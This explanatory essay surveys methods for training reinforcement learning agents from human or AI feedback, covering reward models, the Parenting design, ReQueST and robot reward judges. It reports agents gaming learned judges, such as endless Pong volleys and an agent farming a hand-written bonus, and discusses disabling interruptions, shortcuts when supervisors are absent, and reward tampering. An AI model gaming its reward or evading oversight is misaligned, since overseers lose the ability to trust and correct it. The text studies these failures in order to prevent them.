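The reward model gives every step a number. Write R(A) for the sum of these numbers over clip A. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is then

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the model gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and those of clip B 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The sums are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 2.718/3.718, or 73 percent. If the person chooses A, training raises the rewards for A's steps and lowers those for B's. If the person chooses B, training does the opposite, and the change is almost three times as large (0.73 against 0.27) because the model had given that choice a lower probability. One comparison can't show which step made the difference, so the model learns this from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside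 different ones.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the 73 percent to 0.9 × 73 + 5 = 71 percent. The correction matters more when the difference in reward is large. If R(A) exceeds R(B) by 10 and the person picks B by mistake, the plain formula gives that choice a probability of 1 in 22,000, and the model changes drastically to fit it. The correction raises the probability to 1 in 20.

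The simulated robots needed about 700 comparisons each, and the Atari games needed 5,500. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Saunders and colleagues' supervisor spent about as long checking 20,000 proposed actions in Pong. Each Atari comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of the 50 million in a training run.

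On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on Atari were mixed. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the score counts only completed overtakes. The method also works where nobody knows how to write a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

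### Too late to stop anything

Comparing clips saves labour because the person sees only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, after it has happened, but this also means a comparison can't prevent an accident. When someone prefers a clip in which the agent avoids lava to one in which it falls in, the fall has already happened. The person never sees most accidents. If a program picked Atari clips at random, an accident that happened ten times in a run would have about a 5 percent chance of appearing in any of the selected clips. Christiano and colleagues' program instead prioritised pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differed. This could show the person more unusual events, but on some tasks it worked worse than random choice.

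Even a reward model that has learned to give accidents low scores only penalizes them. Frye and Feige (2019) point out in *Parenting* that an agent would still try dangerous actions repeatedly while searching for the highest total reward.

They also describe a subtler problem. Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every step fits the answers equally well. The constant can still change what the agent does. In one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays stuck for good, or slowly by moving the box in a way it can undo. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the stuck box costs 1:

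| | Steps | Total reward | Total with 1 subtracted from every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Move the box safely | 7 | 1 | −6 |

With the second set of rewards, the agent jams the box. Christiano and colleagues didn't face this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks. When every episode is equally long, adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. In a task that ends at a goal, the designer has to find a suitable constant by experiment, and Frye and Feige note that these experiments can be unsafe too.

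### Asking before an unfamiliar step

Frye and Feige's design, Parenting, trains the policy directly, without a reward model, to predict which action the supervisor would prefer. The agent also asks the supervisor, whom they call the parent, some of its questions before it acts.

At each step the agent looks at the four cells around it and counts how often it has asked about such surroundings before. If the count is f, it pauses to ask with probability pᶠ, so it always asks the first time. It then offers two possible actions. The parent picks one, says either is fine, or rejects both, and after a rejection the agent must suggest others. After ten questions about the same surroundings, the agent has almost stopped asking if p is 0.5, but still asks 90 percent of the time if p is 0.99. In familiar places it mostly acts alone and records short clips, and the parent later compares pairs of clips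 that start from the same state.

The main safety test was a grid with water in which the agent could drown. Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch 1,000 times with each method and counted the deaths before the agent had learned the best policy:

| | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons afterwards only | 47 | none | 51 |
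| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the agent used almost the same number of judgements, about 50. Asking for them before the action instead of afterwards cut deaths from 47 to fewer than one. The remaining deaths presumably happened on steps where the agent didn't ask.

The parent in these experiments was a program that calculated the value of each option exactly and never made a mistake. The water was also always next to the agent when it mattered, so checking the neighbouring cells was enough, whereas an agent driving a car at 70 mph would need to ask much earlier.

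A policy that copies a parent's preferences could also be limited by what the parent understands. Frye and Feige address this by showing the parent gradually longer clips, since a parent who doesn't see why a move is good may still recognise its benefits a few steps later. They tried this in a garden where the agent waters dry plants. The parent's own routine watered about two plants per episode. After 1,000 comparisons at each clip length from one step to four, the agent approached the score of an ordinary learner, which watered more than five. At three to five seconds per comparison, a real parent would have needed three to six hours for this small garden.

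Parenting also did well on the off-switch and absent-supervisor grids, where the agents tested by Leike and colleagues had failed. After 50 questions, the agent never pressed the button that disables interruptions, and it never took the forbidden short cut when the supervisor was away, in 100 trials of each. The second result is less impressive because the agent had trained only with the supervisor present, so it never had the chance to learn that the short cut earns more reward when the supervisor is away. In four of the 100 trials, the supervisor's absence confused the agent and it walked into a wall.

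### Judging behaviour that never happened

People can also judge imagined behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which first trains a model of the environment on recorded experience, then uses it to generate sequences that no agent has carried out. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from these labels. The agent acts in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

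The program searches for four kinds of sequence:

- those on which several reward models disagree most;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal behaviour that the reward model overrates;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger;
- those least like anything the person has labelled so far.

A second term in the search favours sequences that are likely under the environment model. Without it, the program may generate sequences that the person can't make sense of. If its weight is too high, the sequences become ordinary and do little to improve the reward model.

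In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started beside the goal in training and beside the trap in testing. Agents that asked only about real experience rarely went near the trap in training, and they failed in 75 percent of tests. ReQueST could ask about any position, so its reward model recognised every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. But the feedback again came from programs rather than people, and the environment models were learned from random exploration, which can itself cause accidents.

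In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used people both to explore the environment and to train the reward model. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena from its own viewpoint and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. To replace random exploration, 20 contractors steered through the arena, trying to visit everything while staying on it. In two further rounds of work to train the reward model, contractors watched imagined clips and drew a curve for each, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the minimum as soon as it came too near the edge.

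| Human work | People | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely | 20 | 160 |
| Drawing reward curves for 500 random imagined clips | 1 | 8 |
| Drawing curves for 200 clips with very high or low predicted reward | 1 | 2 |

Judging took only 10 of the 170 hours. The other 160 went into the environment model, which people could reuse for other tasks in the same arena.

Even in the easiest arena, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. It lost one point per fall, and when Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10, it failed to learn the task. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents, depending on the size of the arena, so it had at least 45. The contractors caused all of these while exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues say they hadn't tried very hard to prevent them. When they removed every recording that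 contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so it had learned to avoid the edge without any example of a fall.

This worked because a person can mark "too close" to the edge before anything goes wrong. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe grip differs very little from one that drops the cup. One could perhaps train the model on plastic cups and hope that what it learns carries over to porcelain.

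The agent collected only two of the three apples on average, compared with all three for the ordinary agent. It was also very slow, because at every decision it imagined 128 sequences of 100 steps and followed the best one for 50 steps. An episode that lasts 15 seconds at normal speed took 15 minutes on 50 machines. Rahtz and colleagues also chose some of the reward model's settings by running the agent in the real arena, which they admit nobody could do where accidents matter.

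### Letting another model judge

Since then, large pretrained models have taken over some of the judging. A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text, so an engineer can show it a video of a robot, state the task and ask for a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each model rated progress from 1 to 5, and its ratings were compared with human-checked ones. No model was reliable on every kind of task.

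Lee and colleagues then trained two smaller models for this job, and they ranked first and fourth. Public collections of robot videos contain few failures, so the researchers made some from successful videos. They either cut a video off early or changed its instruction, so that a robot picking up a cup appeared to have failed to pick up a spoon. When the larger model rewarded a real robot, the robot learned better than with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as judge, but not as well as with rewards from a person. The invented failures show a robot doing the wrong task or stopping halfway, so they teach a judge little about a robot that breaks something.

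A progress score can miss damage. If a robot knocks over a glass and then completes its task, the final state may still deserve a 5. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) argues that progress scores can be exploited because they don't check whether the judge has understood the scene. It also points out that a judge can contradict itself by scoring one episode higher and then preferring the other in a direct comparison. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains separate judges for progress, comparisons and success. The comparison judge has to describe how the two scenes differ physically before it gives a verdict, which ties the reward to the objects in the task.

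In language-model training, people compare pairs of answers to train a reward model, or another language model does the comparing, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A run has millions of episodes, so only a program can score them all. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training as well.

In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied AI feedback to robotics. They trained a vision-language model to reason about a scene and write short instructions for a robot, such as "move the red block left". An AI judge rewarded an instruction if it meant the same as an expert's recorded instruction. Because the judge compared written instructions, no robot moved during this stage of training and a bad instruction couldn't cause an accident.

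A judge that does well on a fixed set of test episodes, such as Lee and colleagues' 2,831, may still fail in training, because the agent keeps changing its behaviour to earn a higher score.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge overrates one bad attempt in a hundred. If the agent makes 16 bad attempts at a task, there is a 15 percent chance that at least one earns an undeserved reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat that attempt. After enough training, the agent may do little else, and the judge will then overrate most of the attempts it scores.

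Christiano and colleagues observed this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the judge had learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, and the agent sometimes learned to repeat the same volley forever without either side scoring. Early clips show an agent early in training, which never plays long volleys, so the judge could not have learned from them that such volleys are pointless.

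They prevented this by collecting comparisons throughout training. When the agent discovers a trick, a person sees clips of it and prefers other clips, and the reward model learns to score the trick lower. In the Atari runs, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to an eleventh after 50 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips wouldn't outweigh new behaviour.

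ReQueST looks for the tricks earlier, by searching for imagined sequences with the highest predicted reward. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation test, reward models trained only on real experience wrongly predicted that carrying on past the goal, towards the trap, was good. ReQueST found such errors and showed them to the person before any agent could act on them.

The learned judge didn't prevent every exploit. The reward curves in Rahtz and colleagues' arena rose as the agent neared an apple, so the agent would have earned most by standing in front of one. To make it eat the apple, they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent learned to collect the bonus repeatedly by turning sharply away from the apple and then looking back. The contractors' labels couldn't fix this, because the flaw was in a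 rule the researchers had written by hand.

Testing the judge in advance gives only limited reassurance. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that robots performed better when trained with judges that made smaller errors on unseen episodes (correlation 0.83). But Rahtz and colleagues found that their reward model's test error predicted the agent's performance rather poorly. They think one reason is that the clips people had judged didn't cover the places the agent later went, which is also why a Blocker can pass its test and then fail.

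Fresh labels help only if the person recognises what is wrong. An AI judge labelling the new clips instead is likely to repeat the mistake that the agent has learned to exploit. Rahtz and colleagues expect people to recognise the dangers in today's tasks, but they warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't detect. Labels can also come too late. In Pong, a person could correct the judge after watching a few pointless volleys. With a catastrophic action, the first clip that could correct the judge may be a recording of the accident, unless the agent has asked a person beforehand or a model has generated a clip of the accident accurate enough for someone to recognise it.
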